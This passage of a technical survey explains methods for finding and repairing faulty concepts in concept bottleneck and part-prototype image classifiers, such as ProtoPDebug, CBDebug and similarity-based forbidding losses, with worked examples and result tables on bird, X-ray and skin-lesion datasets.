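Here $\ell_S$ is the label loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Fifty concepts have $2^{50}$ possible subsets, so the training procedure samples a few random correction steps for each batch. The penalty can change the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept scores. Otherwise, the model could lower the penalty by changing its concept predictions, possibly for the worse.

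The researchers first trained 10,500 small models on synthetic data with five known concepts and 2 to 15 missing ones, and checked every order of corrections. Without either loss, 84 percent of correction sequences passed through a harmful state. Adding $L_{\text{int}}$ removed the average harm at the end of the sequence but not along the way. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ as well reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7 percent. Harmful sequences were more common when the label depended more on missing concepts, but the largest partial harm did not increase.

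The experiment on CUB used 80 different incomplete sets of 50 concepts and models trained with a side channel of 32 units. Each model's concepts were corrected in 512 random orders. $L_{\text{int}}$ reduced the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting all the concepts became slightly helpful on average. The table shows the results when only some of the concepts had been corrected.

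| | With $L_{\text{int}}$ | With both losses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, averaged over concept sets | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Label accuracy without corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of concept scores | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The new loss clearly helps and barely reduces accuracy. Without either loss, label accuracy was 77.9 percent and concept error was 0.141, so adding either one slightly increased the concept error.

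On this dataset, harmful states were very common under the earlier loss, but the average harm was small. The 91.2 percent figure includes any sequence in which the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at some intermediate point. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct species, so an increase of 0.0054 lowers a probability of 60 percent to about 59.7 percent. With both losses, the probability falls to 59.98 percent.

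An average increase in loss can hide serious harm to a few cases. In the test set of 2,374 photographs, an average increase of 0.0054 could mean that the probability given to the correct species fell by over 70 percent for ten photographs and stayed the same for the rest. In a medical model, those ten cases could be patients. A builder should also record the largest increase in loss for any single example.

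The "true" values in this experiment were the crowdworkers' marks for each photograph, which contain many mistakes, so some harmful steps may have come from wrong corrections. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that the random order is another limitation, because people choose which concepts to correct. Random orders also produce combinations of concepts that would never occur together. A test for a particular hospital or laboratory should use the concepts its staff are likely to check, in the order they would check them, with values supplied by people who see only the image.

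## Locating the fault in the concepts or in their weights

Correcting a concept score at test time fixes only one prediction. A lasting repair must change the model, so the builder first needs to know which part is faulty. The encoder may detect a concept badly, or the label predictor may give a well-detected concept the wrong weight. Teso and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tackled these two faults separately. Bontempelli and colleagues propose a procedure that covers both. It starts from one decision whose explanation (the list of weights and concept scores) looks wrong.

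### Three steps

1. Check whether the explanation contains a subset of good concepts that is enough to give the right label for this input. Good concepts are those that meet the four requirements of sufficiency, independence, meaning and ease of interpretation.
2. If it does, leave the concepts alone and correct the weights.
3. If it does not, correct the concepts until such a subset exists.

The concepts come first because nobody can decide how much "bone spurs" should count before knowing that its score tracks bone spurs. Once the concepts are good, Bontempelli and colleagues require the weights to rank them by relevance to the task and to be zero or close to zero for irrelevant concepts.

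Weights can rank concepts in the right order without excluding irrelevant ones, and vice versa. Suppose a knee model has separate, accurate scores for bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and a scanner's mark. Spurs should matter most, and the mark should not matter at all. With weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, the order is correct but the mark still affects the diagnosis. With weights of 1, 2 and 0, the mark has no effect, but narrowing counts more than spurs.

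The invented X-ray model has a different fault. Its weights of 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing are medically correct, but its "bone spurs" score responds to the scanner mark. Narrowing is the only good concept left, and it does not determine the label, so the procedure leads to step 3. Setting the weight for "bone spurs" to 0 instead would stop the mark from affecting the result, but the sum could then never exceed 1.5, so the model would not call any knee severe.

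After each round of corrections, the builder retrains both parts of the model, because a change in one affects what the other should learn. Retraining continues until accuracy or explanation quality stops changing much. The builder then stops or examines another decision, which a person or a program can choose.

### Finding out what a concept responds to

The first step depends on a person understanding the concepts, usually by looking at the training images, or parts of them, that score highest on each one. But examples alone can mislead. A user who sees a patch with a yellow square may assume that the concept responds to the shape and approve it, when it really responds to the colour and also fires on yellow circles.

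Real networks have this problem. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, studied a network with 2,000 prototypes trained on CUB. They altered copies of each photograph by shifting the hue, warping the shape, smoothing the texture, or reducing the contrast or saturation. A characteristic matters to a prototype if changing it lowers the similarity score. They tuned the five alterations to shift the network's internal features by the same average amount, so the effects would be comparable.

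One prototype showed what looked like webbed feet, but it responded far more to hue than to shape. Another seemed to show a red eye but responded little to hue. No ground truth exists for what a prototype means, so Nauta and colleagues checked these results against high-scoring photographs of other species. The first prototype had matched red feet, and the second had matched dark and light stripes around the eye. Four pelican prototypes looked alike to a person, but one responded mainly to shape and contrast, two to hue and one to texture.

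An attribution map, the general form of a saliency map, can help if it covers properties such as colour and shape. A map of pixels only shows where the evidence is. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) illustrates the difference with handwritten digits that each had their own colour in training. When the colours changed in testing, a network's accuracy fell from 100 to 23 percent. It classified a zero in the colour of the training nines as a nine, and the pixel map highlighted the zero without showing that the network had relied on its colour.

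A simpler aid is to show several patches for each prototype, as the networks in *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) are built to do. If a yellow square appears beside a yellow circle and a yellow star, the prototype probably represents colour.

Bontempelli and colleagues point out that a person can judge a concept's quality without knowing everything it responds to, but must understand its full meaning to judge its weight. A concept that nobody can interpret fails the first step, the quality check, and needs to be corrected or replaced.

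### Why forbidding a concept by its number fails

For ordinary networks, there is already a way to correct what a prediction depends on. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add a penalty to the training loss when a network uses inputs that a person has marked irrelevant. Bontempelli and colleagues write the general form as

$$\ell_{\text{attr}} = \sum_i (1 - m_i)\, a_i(x)^2$$

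where $a_i(x)$ is the influence of input $i$ on the prediction, and $m_i$ is 1 if that input is relevant and 0 if not. Ross and colleagues measure influence with gradients.

They tested the penalty on digit images with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. Without the penalty, the network was right on 99.6 percent of training images and 55 percent of test images. Penalising the use of the patch fixed this. In a simpler task with two equally valid rules, the network always learned the rule about the corners of the image. When they penalised the use of the corners, it learned the other rule. Marking 50 images, 0.2 percent of the dataset, was enough if every training batch included marked images.

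The obvious adaptation to a concept bottleneck model is to replace the influence $a_i$ with the concept weight $w_j$. This can work if the concepts are fixed. Bontempelli and colleagues give two reasons why it fails when the model is still learning them:

- A concept can change during training. The instruction "do not use concept 1" then applies to something the user never saw, and may penalise a good concept.
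- The model can learn the forbidden concept again under another number, where the penalty does not apply.

In their example, half of the positive images contain a green circle and the other half a pink triangle. By accident, every positive training image also contains a yellow square. A part-prototype network with two prototypes for the positive class could cover all the positive training images by learning the circle and the triangle, but the square covers them by itself, so training can favor it. If a user forbids prototype 1 because it matches the square, prototype 2 can learn the square instead. Training accuracy stays at 100 percent, but the network still fails on positive images without a square.

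Forbidden concepts can also persist in real networks, even under a penalty meant to prevent their return. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) reports that in one bird classifier retrained on a user's feedback, 21 prototypes, 6.3 percent of the total, still matched artificial patches unrelated to the birds. The user may have missed some of these prototypes.

### Penalising similarity to a forbidden concept

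Bontempelli and colleagues' solution is to keep a memory of the forbidden concepts themselves, rather than their numbers. Their loss penalises weight on any current concept that resembles one in the memory:

$$\ell_{\text{aggr}} = \sum_{c \in M(x,y)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j^{(y)}(x)^2\, \kappa(c, c_j)$$

Here $M(x,y)$ contains the concepts that a user has marked irrelevant to the decision, $c_j$ is the model's current concept $j$, and $\kappa$ measures the similarity between $c_j$ and a concept in $M(x,y)$ on a scale from 0 to 1. If a forbidden concept moves to a different index $j$, it is still similar to the one stored in $M(x,y)$, so its weight still adds to the loss.

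The result depends on how one measures similarity. One option is co-activation, meaning how strongly two concepts respond to the same inputs:

$$\kappa_{\text{act}}(c, c') = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(c(x)\, c'(x))^{\rho}\big]$$

The average runs over inputs, in practice the training images, and $\rho$ controls the smoothness of the measure. Bontempelli and colleagues identify a weakness in it. In a task that separates cars from plants, "wheel" and "license plate" both respond to cars and not to plants, so the measure treats them as similar. They therefore propose comparing where the concepts respond:

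$$\kappa_{\text{attr}}(c, c') = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\langle \text{attr}(c, x),\, \text{attr}(c', x)\rangle^{\rho}\big]$$

Here $\text{attr}(c,x)$ is the attribution map of concept $c$ on input $x$, and the inner product is large when two maps highlight the same pixels. A wheel and a license plate occupy different pixels, so the similarity between their maps is low.

The coloured-shapes example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose half of the training images are positive and the negative ones contain none of the three shapes. Each concept scores 1 if its shape is present and 0 if not. Let $\rho$ be 1, and let each map have length 1 and cover only its own shape. The stored square and a relearned square respond together on half of all images, so their similarity is 0.5 by both measures. The square and the circle respond together on a quarter of all images but never in the same place, so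 their similarity is 0.25 by co-activation and 0 by location, as it is for the square and the triangle.

The table compares three models after a user has forbidden concept 1, which was the yellow square when the user forbade it. The last three columns give the penalty on a positive image.

| Concepts and weights | By number | By co-activation | By location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: square (weight 1), 2: circle (weight 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
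| 1: circle (weight 0), 2: square (weight 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1: circle (weight 1), 2: triangle (weight 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The old penalty is 0 for the second model, which has only moved the square, and 1 for the third, which is the model the user wants. Co-activation penalises the second model but penalises the third just as much, since $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Only the comparison by location favours the third model over the second.

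Location also has a weakness, because the colour and shape of one object occupy the same pixels. If a user forbids "yellow" but wants to keep "square", pixel maps would show the two as nearly identical, and the loss would discourage both. A builder would then need attribution maps that separate colour from shape.

Bontempelli and colleagues expect the loss to handle redundant concepts because it penalises every copy of a forbidden one. It does, but because it squares the weights, the total penalty shrinks when the model divides its weight among copies. One square concept with a weight of 1 adds 0.5 to the loss. Two copies with weights of 0.5 have the same effect on the class score but add $2 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, and ten copies with weights of 0.1 add 0.05. The strength of the penalty therefore has to allow for the number of concepts.

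For part-prototype networks, Bontempelli and colleagues also suggest a measure that takes less computation, the inner product of two prototypes' vectors. It avoids comparing responses on every image, but they acknowledge that its meaning is less obvious, which makes the penalty harder to control.

The memory can also store feedback that applies to more than one image. For example, a user can forbid "snow" for every image of a wolf but allow it for the class "winter", or forbid a scanner artefact for every class. This saves the user from marking the same fault repeatedly.

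### Correcting the concepts themselves

If the procedure leads to step 3, the user chooses which concepts to repair first. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest starting with those whose weights are largest in absolute value, unless a better order is apparent. Their main idea for the repair is that methods for explaining and correcting labels can also explain and correct concepts, because a concept score is a network output just like a label.

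The simplest correction is to supply more concept labels, but these can repeat the bias that caused the fault. At the home hospital in the X-ray example, the faulty "bone spurs" score already agrees with the true labels on 98 percent of films, so more labels from that hospital would do little to change the encoder. Labels from a hospital without that scanner would expose the error.

The other correction applies to the concept's explanation. A radiologist could mark the corner of the film as irrelevant to "bone spurs", and training would then penalise the encoder if the corner influenced that score. The older penalty is suitable here because the inputs are pixels, which do not change their meaning during training as learned concepts do. However, the user may have to mark a different area in each image.

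Both corrections require a concept whose intended meaning is fairly clear, such as "leaves" or "wheels". Training can also produce concepts that separate the classes but look like random blobs to a person. Nobody can say what the right label or evidence for such a concept would be, so Bontempelli and colleagues recommend forbidding it with the similarity-based loss.

They also propose a more ambitious remedy, which they call conceptification. The builder replaces an opaque concept with a small concept model of its own, trained to reproduce the original scores from simpler concepts such as colour, shape and texture. For example, the yellow-square concept might become

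$$c(x) = 0.9 \cdot \text{yellow}(x) + 0.1 \cdot \text{square}(x)$$

A yellow circle scores 0.9 and a blue square only 0.1, so a user can see that the concept mostly detects yellow. If the user wanted a shape detector, the fault is in the small model's weights, and step 2 applies to that model. The explanation is faithful because the small model replaces the original.

The simpler concepts can also be faulty, so this only moves the question of what a concept means to a lower level. The small model may also fail to reproduce a concept that does not break down neatly into simpler ones. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest replacing only some concepts, such as those that need frequent correction.

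### Earlier methods that corrected one part

Stammer and colleagues' main experiment shows what correcting the weights alone can achieve. They generated scenes of simple objects in three classes. Images in the first class contain a large cube, which is always grey in training, and a large cylinder. In the second class, a small sphere is always metal in training. The cube's colour and the sphere's material vary at test time.

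Their model first lists the size, shape, colour and material of each object, and a second network predicts the class from that list. They assumed the list was nearly perfect and corrected only the second network. Its explanations show which properties it used, and simulated feedback based on the true class rules indicated which ones it should use. For comparison, they used outlines of the relevant objects to correct an ordinary network's heat maps.

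| Model | Accuracy with the training correlations | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6% | 70.3% |
| Ordinary network, corrected heat maps | 99.7% | 70.8% |
| Concept-based model | 98.6% | 81.7% |
| Concept-based model, corrected explanations | 100.0% | 91.3% |

Corrected heat maps hardly helped, because an outline of the cube includes its grey colour. Feedback on the listed properties could separate shape from colour. But when Stammer and colleagues gave the second network the true list of properties, it became nearly perfect. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the concepts they had assumed to be sound, and correcting the weights could not remove those errors.

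They also tried a single rule for all images, that grey should never matter. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0 to 83.5 percent, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 percent. Since the three classes are equally common, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 percent. Results varied considerably between runs, but a correction for one class still needs checking on the others.

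In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) worked on the concepts instead. Their data were word counts from restaurant reviews and medical codes from the records of patients with depression. A concept is a list of these words or codes, and it is present if at least one appears. The user starts each list with one feature, and the program proposes others. For the concept "anxiety", a user might accept the drug lorazepam but reject a code for insomnia, even if that code would improve the predictions.

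The program finds the features that would most improve label accuracy, then proposes the one most like those the user has already accepted. After each accepted proposal, it refits the weights. Lage and Doshi-Velez compared this with two other ways of learning concepts from feedback. In one, users labelled individual reviews or patients. In the other, users guided a topic model, which groups features that tend to occur together.

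| Method | Concepts, reviews | Labels, reviews | Concepts, patients | Labels, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting features | 70.7% | 78.0% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| Labelling reviews or patients | 61.2% | 75.3% | 59.8% | 58.1% |
| Guided topic model | 59.6% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 61.1% |
| Random forest without concepts | – | 93.5% | – | 67.0% |

Ten proposals per concept gave the most accurate concepts on both datasets. The topic model predicted restaurant ratings better with worse concepts, one of which combined "creamy" with "vegas". All three predicted labels less accurately than the random forest, by about 12 to 18 points on the reviews and 6 to 9 on the patient data.

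The users were simulated and accepted exactly the features on a hand-made list. Lage and Doshi-Velez caution that a real user might accept a feature that seems right but makes the concept worse. The method also relies on features with readable names, such as words and medical codes. Pixels have no such names, so Bontempelli and colleagues would have to extend the method before using it on images.

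### Faults that the procedure can miss

Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of single decisions do not reveal every fault. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, describe one reason. A program that chooses which cases to show a person usually picks those it is unsure about, so it rarely shows its confident mistakes. The person then sees a flattering selection. Popordanoska and colleagues call this narrative bias and measure it as

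$$\text{NB} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(x_t) - R_T$$

where $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's loss on the case shown in round $t$, and $R_T$ is its average loss on all cases after $T$ rounds. If the model is wrong on 5 percent of the cases shown and 20 percent of all cases, the bias is −0.15.

They demonstrated the problem with 100 red points in 25 clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. After 140 rounds, the program's questions were still concentrated around the red clusters it had already found and missed the others. They propose summarising the whole model in a set of short rules, typically 5 to 30, and letting the person look for mistakes. This takes more effort than reading one explanation, and a short summary can misrepresent a complicated model. They suggest using the summary alongside explanations of single decisions.

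Other faults lie outside the procedure, and feedback on concepts or weights cannot repair them. Bontempelli and colleagues name poor training settings, a network too small for the task, and training that fails to converge.

The proposal also came without experiments, and Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, still list the lack of empirical evaluation as its weakness. Four of the researchers who made the proposal tested a related penalty in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022). But that penalty changes the prototypes, not their weights, so the tests do not show whether the similarity-based loss on weights works.

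## Repairing or removing faulty concepts and retraining

That related penalty is part of ProtoPDebug, a tool that Bontempelli and colleagues built for repairing part-prototype networks. It works on the prototypes themselves, and they tested it with people who had no training in machine learning or birds.

### Forbidding some patches and keeping others

A debugging session starts with a trained network. For each prototype, the program shows the user the training images that trigger it most strongly, with the responding area highlighted. If the area shows something irrelevant, such as the sky behind a bird, the user rejects the prototype. The program then cuts out the box that contains 95 percent of the prototype's response, converts it to a point in the network's feature space, and adds it to a set of forbidden concepts. The user can forbid the concept for one class or for all of them. If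 a prototype looks especially good, the user can approve it, and the program adds its cut-out to a set of valid concepts. After the user has judged every prototype, the program retrains the network and a new round begins. The session ends when the user finds nothing more to reject.

Retraining adds two terms to the network's usual loss. For $K$ classes, let $P_y$ be the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden cut-outs, $V_y$ its valid ones, and $a(p,q)$ the response of prototype $p$ to a patch $q$. The forgetting loss and the remembering loss are

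$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\; \max_{p \in P_y,\, f \in F_y} a(p, f) \qquad\qquad \ell_{\text{rem}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\; \min_{p \in P_y,\, v \in V_y} a(p, v)$$

The response depends only on the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and the patch:

$$a = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the response is 9.2 if the prototype coincides with the forbidden cut-out, 0.69 at a squared distance of 1, and 0.10 at 10. In each class, the forgetting loss penalises whichever prototype is closest to a forbidden cut-out, so the penalty still applies if a different prototype learns the rejected patch.

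The remembering loss raises the weakest response of any prototype to any approved cut-out of its class, which helps the network keep good concepts over several rounds. Bontempelli and colleagues consider it especially important when artefacts are so common that the network has difficulty finding anything else. Its drawback is that if a user approves both a head and a wing, it pulls every prototype of that class towards both.

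### Tests with coloured squares and natural backgrounds

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the forgetting loss on a fault they had planted. Using five bird species from CUB, they added a coloured square to every training photograph of three species, with a different colour for each. The test photographs had no squares. An ordinary part-prototype network learned the squares and did badly on the test. ProtoPDebug received one forbidden cut-out per colour and matched a network trained on photographs without squares. It still occasionally learned to use water, which was not on the forbidden list.

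The second test used natural backgrounds and real users. The researchers chose the five species whose backgrounds misled the network most, and recruited people online. In each round, a new group of ten people judged whether the highlighted patches covered part of the bird or only background. The program forbade a patch if at least 80 percent of the group called it background. The task was easy, and people took an average of six seconds per image, with 96 percent agreement. With ten prototypes and five images for each, a round would take one person about five minutes.

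At first the network relied on branches for two species and on sky for a third. After the first correction it mostly avoided these but began using the sea for another species. After two rounds of corrections, users accepted every prototype. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. This score combines how many of a species' photographs the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species. The share of a prototype's response that fell on the bird, averaged over all ten, rose from 0.72 to 0.90.

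Better-placed prototypes did not always improve predictions. Most of the improvement came from two species, which each gained 0.26 in F1. For another species, the share of the response on the bird increased from 0.79 to 0.95, but F1 rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

The last test was to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, where earlier research had found that networks rely on artefacts of how hospitals took or annotated the images. Bontempelli and colleagues trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative images, and tested on 597 positive and 1,147 negative ones from other collections. Members of their own laboratory gave the feedback. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over four rounds, which is a large improvement, but the model is still not a useful diagnostic tool. If the score refers to the positive class, calling every test image positive would already give 0.51.

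### Marking the relevant area in each image

Another way to correct prototypes is to have an expert outline the relevant area in individual images. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) did this for mammograms in *IAIA-BL*. Their network classifies the edge of a breast mass as smooth, blurred or spiky, then predicts cancer from the scores for those three types alone. An ordinary part-prototype network classified the edges with high validation accuracy, but it used medically irrelevant parts of the image.

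A radiologist therefore marked the informative part of the edge on 30 images from a collection of 1,136. For an annotated image $i$, training adds the penalty

$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{same class}} \big\|(1 - m_i) \odot A_{ij}\big\| \;+\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{other classes}} \big\|A_{ij}\big\|$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is a map of where prototype $j$ responds, $m_i$ is 1 on relevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. Prototypes of the image's own class should respond only inside the marked area, and other prototypes should not respond at all. Images without detailed marks had a rough box around the mass, and the penalty applied outside the box.

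| | Ordinary part-prototype network | IAIA-BL |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest responses inside the mass | 51% | 94% |
| Strongest responses on the marked edge | 24% | 41% |
| AUC for the type of edge | 0.911 | 0.951 |

The prototypes moved onto the mass, but more than half of their strongest responses still missed the part of the edge that the radiologist considered informative. The difference in AUC is uncertain because the test set had only 78 images. Barnett and colleagues also changed how the network computes similarity, averaging the best 5 percent of patches instead of using only the best one, so the marks may not account for all of the improvement.

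Bontempelli and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback on the coloured squares. With outlines on three images, as much feedback as ProtoPDebug received, IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected network. More outlines helped, but even with outlines on every training image, IAIA-BL did not match the network trained on images without the squares. They explain that an outline applies to only one image, while a forbidden square is irrelevant wherever it appears.

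This test favours ProtoPDebug because squares of one colour look the same in every photograph, so a single example describes them all. The edges of breast masses vary much more. Outlines also specify what is relevant, so they exclude every kind of background at once, including the water that ProtoPDebug missed. The test did not measure this advantage, which matters when an expert can point to the right evidence but cannot list everything the model should ignore.

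### Why deleting a concept is not enough

Deleting the faulty concept by setting its weights to zero would be simpler, and sometimes it works. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* reports that people corrected a part-prototype network for medical images by switching off unwanted prototypes. But Enouen and Galhotra describe two ways deletion can fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it has little else to use.

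Their experiments show both problems. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds in which 95 percent of training photographs show the bird on a matching background. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handles worst. One model was PIP-Net, a part-prototype network with roughly 100 to 200 concepts. The other was a post-hoc model with only about 10 to 30 written concepts, which it scores using CLIP.

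Deleting the background concepts raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy from 71.9 to 74.4 percent but lowered the post-hoc model's from 25.8 to 13.9 percent. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the post-hoc model had relied on the background instead of useful concepts, so the deletion left it with too little to predict from.

Retraining on the same photographs does not solve this, because the background still predicts the label. The post-hoc model had used "harbor" and "lake" to recognise water birds, and "forest" and "tree" to recognise land birds. After deletion and ordinary retraining, it used "water" and "bamboo" instead.

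In a part-prototype network, another prototype can relearn an artefact after the prototype that represented it is deleted, as in the yellow-square example. Freezing the other prototypes prevents this, but Bontempelli and colleagues point out that these prototypes may not be good enough to replace the deleted one, because the network never had to rely on them.

### Turning a judgment about a concept into weights on images

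Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the rejected concepts no longer predict the label. A user first marks the unwanted concepts, and the program deletes them. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. Score every training image on the rejected concepts, using the original encoder. These scores indicate, for example, how much water each photograph seems to show, so nobody has to label backgrounds by hand.
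2. Give each image a weight that makes the label independent of those scores.
3. Add rejected concepts to some of the images without changing their labels.
4. Retrain the model on the weighted and altered images.

The second step uses a technique called permutation weighting. The program pairs each image's scores $v$ with its label $y$, then makes a second dataset by shuffling the labels at random, which breaks any link between the two. A classifier learns to tell which dataset a pair came from. If $\eta$ is its estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled dataset, the weight is

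$$u = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs, half of water birds and half of land birds, and the background matches the bird in 90 percent of each group. Shuffling the labels gives about 250 photographs for each combination of bird and background. Each matching pair occurs 450 times in the original data and 250 times in the shuffled data, so $\eta = 250/700 \approx 0.36$ and $u = 250/450 \approx 0.56$. For each mismatched pair, $\eta = 250/300 \approx 0.83$ and $u = 250/50 = 5$.

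| Bird | Background | Photographs | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Water | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Water | Land | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Land | Land | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Land | Water | 50 | 5 | 250 |

With these weights, photographs with water in the background carry half of the total weight for each kind of bird, so knowing the background does not help to predict the bird. The calculation assumes that the scores record the background perfectly and that the classifier estimates $\eta$ correctly, but neither assumption holds exactly in practice. The next table compares the average weights that CBDebug assigned using one participant's feedback with the weights that would make bird and background independent in Waterbirds, calculated from the number of photographs in each group.

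| Bird | Background | Photographs | Weight needed | CBDebug's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Land | Water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Water | Land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Water | Water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

CBDebug's weights reduce the correlation between bird type and background but don't remove it. Before weighting, the background is water for 95 percent of water birds and 5 percent of land birds. After weighting, it is water for about 61 and 12 percent, whereas both would be 26 percent if bird type and background were independent. The model can therefore still gain something from using the background.

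Large weights also make training unstable, because a few images have a large influence. The third step addresses this by altering images with low weights, which are the ones most likely to fit the unwanted pattern. The probability of altering image $i$ is

$$p_i = \left(\frac{u_{\max} - u_i}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the value used for most datasets, an image whose weight lies halfway between the extremes has a 25 percent chance. For PIP-Net, the program pastes patches of rejected concepts into the image, so a water bird on a lake might gain a patch of bamboo. For the post-hoc model, it blends 75 percent of the photograph with 25 percent of a picture of a rejected concept. The bird's label stays the same, so training penalises the model if it relies on the added bamboo.

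In the last step, CBDebug retrains PIP-Net completely, so PIP-Net can learn new concepts. In the post-hoc model, CBDebug retrains only the weights on the existing concepts, so it can correct how the model uses those concepts but not how CLIP scores them.

### Accuracy on the worst-served group

Six computer science graduate students marked the unwanted concepts for both models on two datasets. The second, MetaShift, contains photographs of cats and dogs in which the species is correlated with an indoor or outdoor setting. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

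| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Deletion only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug, weights only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug, altered images only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
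| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved on the original in all four cases, by 4.8 to 26.1 percentage points, without lowering average accuracy. The largest gain is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 16 points between sessions. In that case, the weights alone did slightly better than the full method. With only two possible answers, 51.9 percent on the worst group is little better than guessing.

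ProtoPDebug made no difference here, although it had worked well in its own tests. This may be because those tests used five species with two prototypes each, so forbidding a few patches covered most of the problem. Waterbirds has many different land and water scenes, and PIP-Net has far more prototypes that can learn them. ProtoPDebug also leaves the training images unchanged, so the background remains just as useful for predicting the label.

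Enouen and Galhotra also tested two methods that need no feedback. Both use a network's behavior during training to estimate which images go against the bias, then give those images more weight. The better one, Learning from Failure, raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 75.4 percent on Waterbirds and 56.0 percent on MetaShift. CBDebug scored 4.0 and 1.3 points higher, and these margins are a fairer estimate of what human feedback added than the comparison with the original model. Feedback also lets a person decide what to remove. An expert may want to keep a "spurious" concept that is reliable where the model will be used.

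### Feedback from people and from a language model

Participants agreed much more about image patches than about written concepts. Agreement was 97.9 percent on Waterbirds and 82.4 percent on MetaShift for PIP-Net's patches, compared with 51.4 and 44.8 percent for the post-hoc model's written concepts. A written name is quick to read but does not show what the model responds to. One of the original model's top five concepts for cats was "mouse", which a reviewer might reasonably take to mean either an animal that cats chase or a computer accessory found indoors.

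Enouen and Galhotra then replaced the participants with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which classified each written concept as a physical attribute of the object or as merely correlated with the label. This cost little, so they added two datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blonde from dark hair, with gender as the unwanted cue. ISIC contains images of skin lesions with seven unwanted cues, such as rulers and ink marks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the post-hoc model, except for ISIC, where it gives the AUC.

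| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 0.39 |
| Deletion only | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 0.42 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 0.38 |
| CBDebug, weights only | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 0.53 |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 0.58 |

The language model's feedback worked about as well as people's on the two datasets that both had reviewed. The model rejected more concepts than people did, which may explain why deletion alone was even more damaging on Waterbirds. CBDebug gained 42.6 points on CelebA, although average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 percent. On ISIC, it raised the AUC from worse than chance to slightly better than chance.

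Higher worst-group accuracy did not always come with sensible explanations. On Waterbirds, the corrected post-hoc model's top concepts all described birds, but three of the five for water birds were orange wings, orange eyes and an orange nape. On CelebA, the two most important concepts for blonde hair were "less visible roots" and "more visible roots", which contradict each other. Those for dark hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house". The model no longer relied on "male face" and "female face", but its new explanations still made little sense. Anyone who repairs a model to improve its explanations should therefore review the concepts again after retraining.

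### Editing without full retraining

Retraining a large model after every correction is slow. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead estimates what retraining would produce, using influence functions, which approximate how a change in the training data would change a model's parameters. The basic calculation is one step of Newton's method:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - H^{-1} g$$

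Here $\theta$ is the current parameters, and $g$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the loss after the edit. Suppose an edit changes the loss for a single parameter to $(\theta - 3)^2$, and the parameter is currently 1. The slope is $-4$ and the curvature is 2, so the estimate is $1 + 4/2 = 3$, which minimizes the loss. For a neural network, whose loss is not a parabola, the estimate is approximate.

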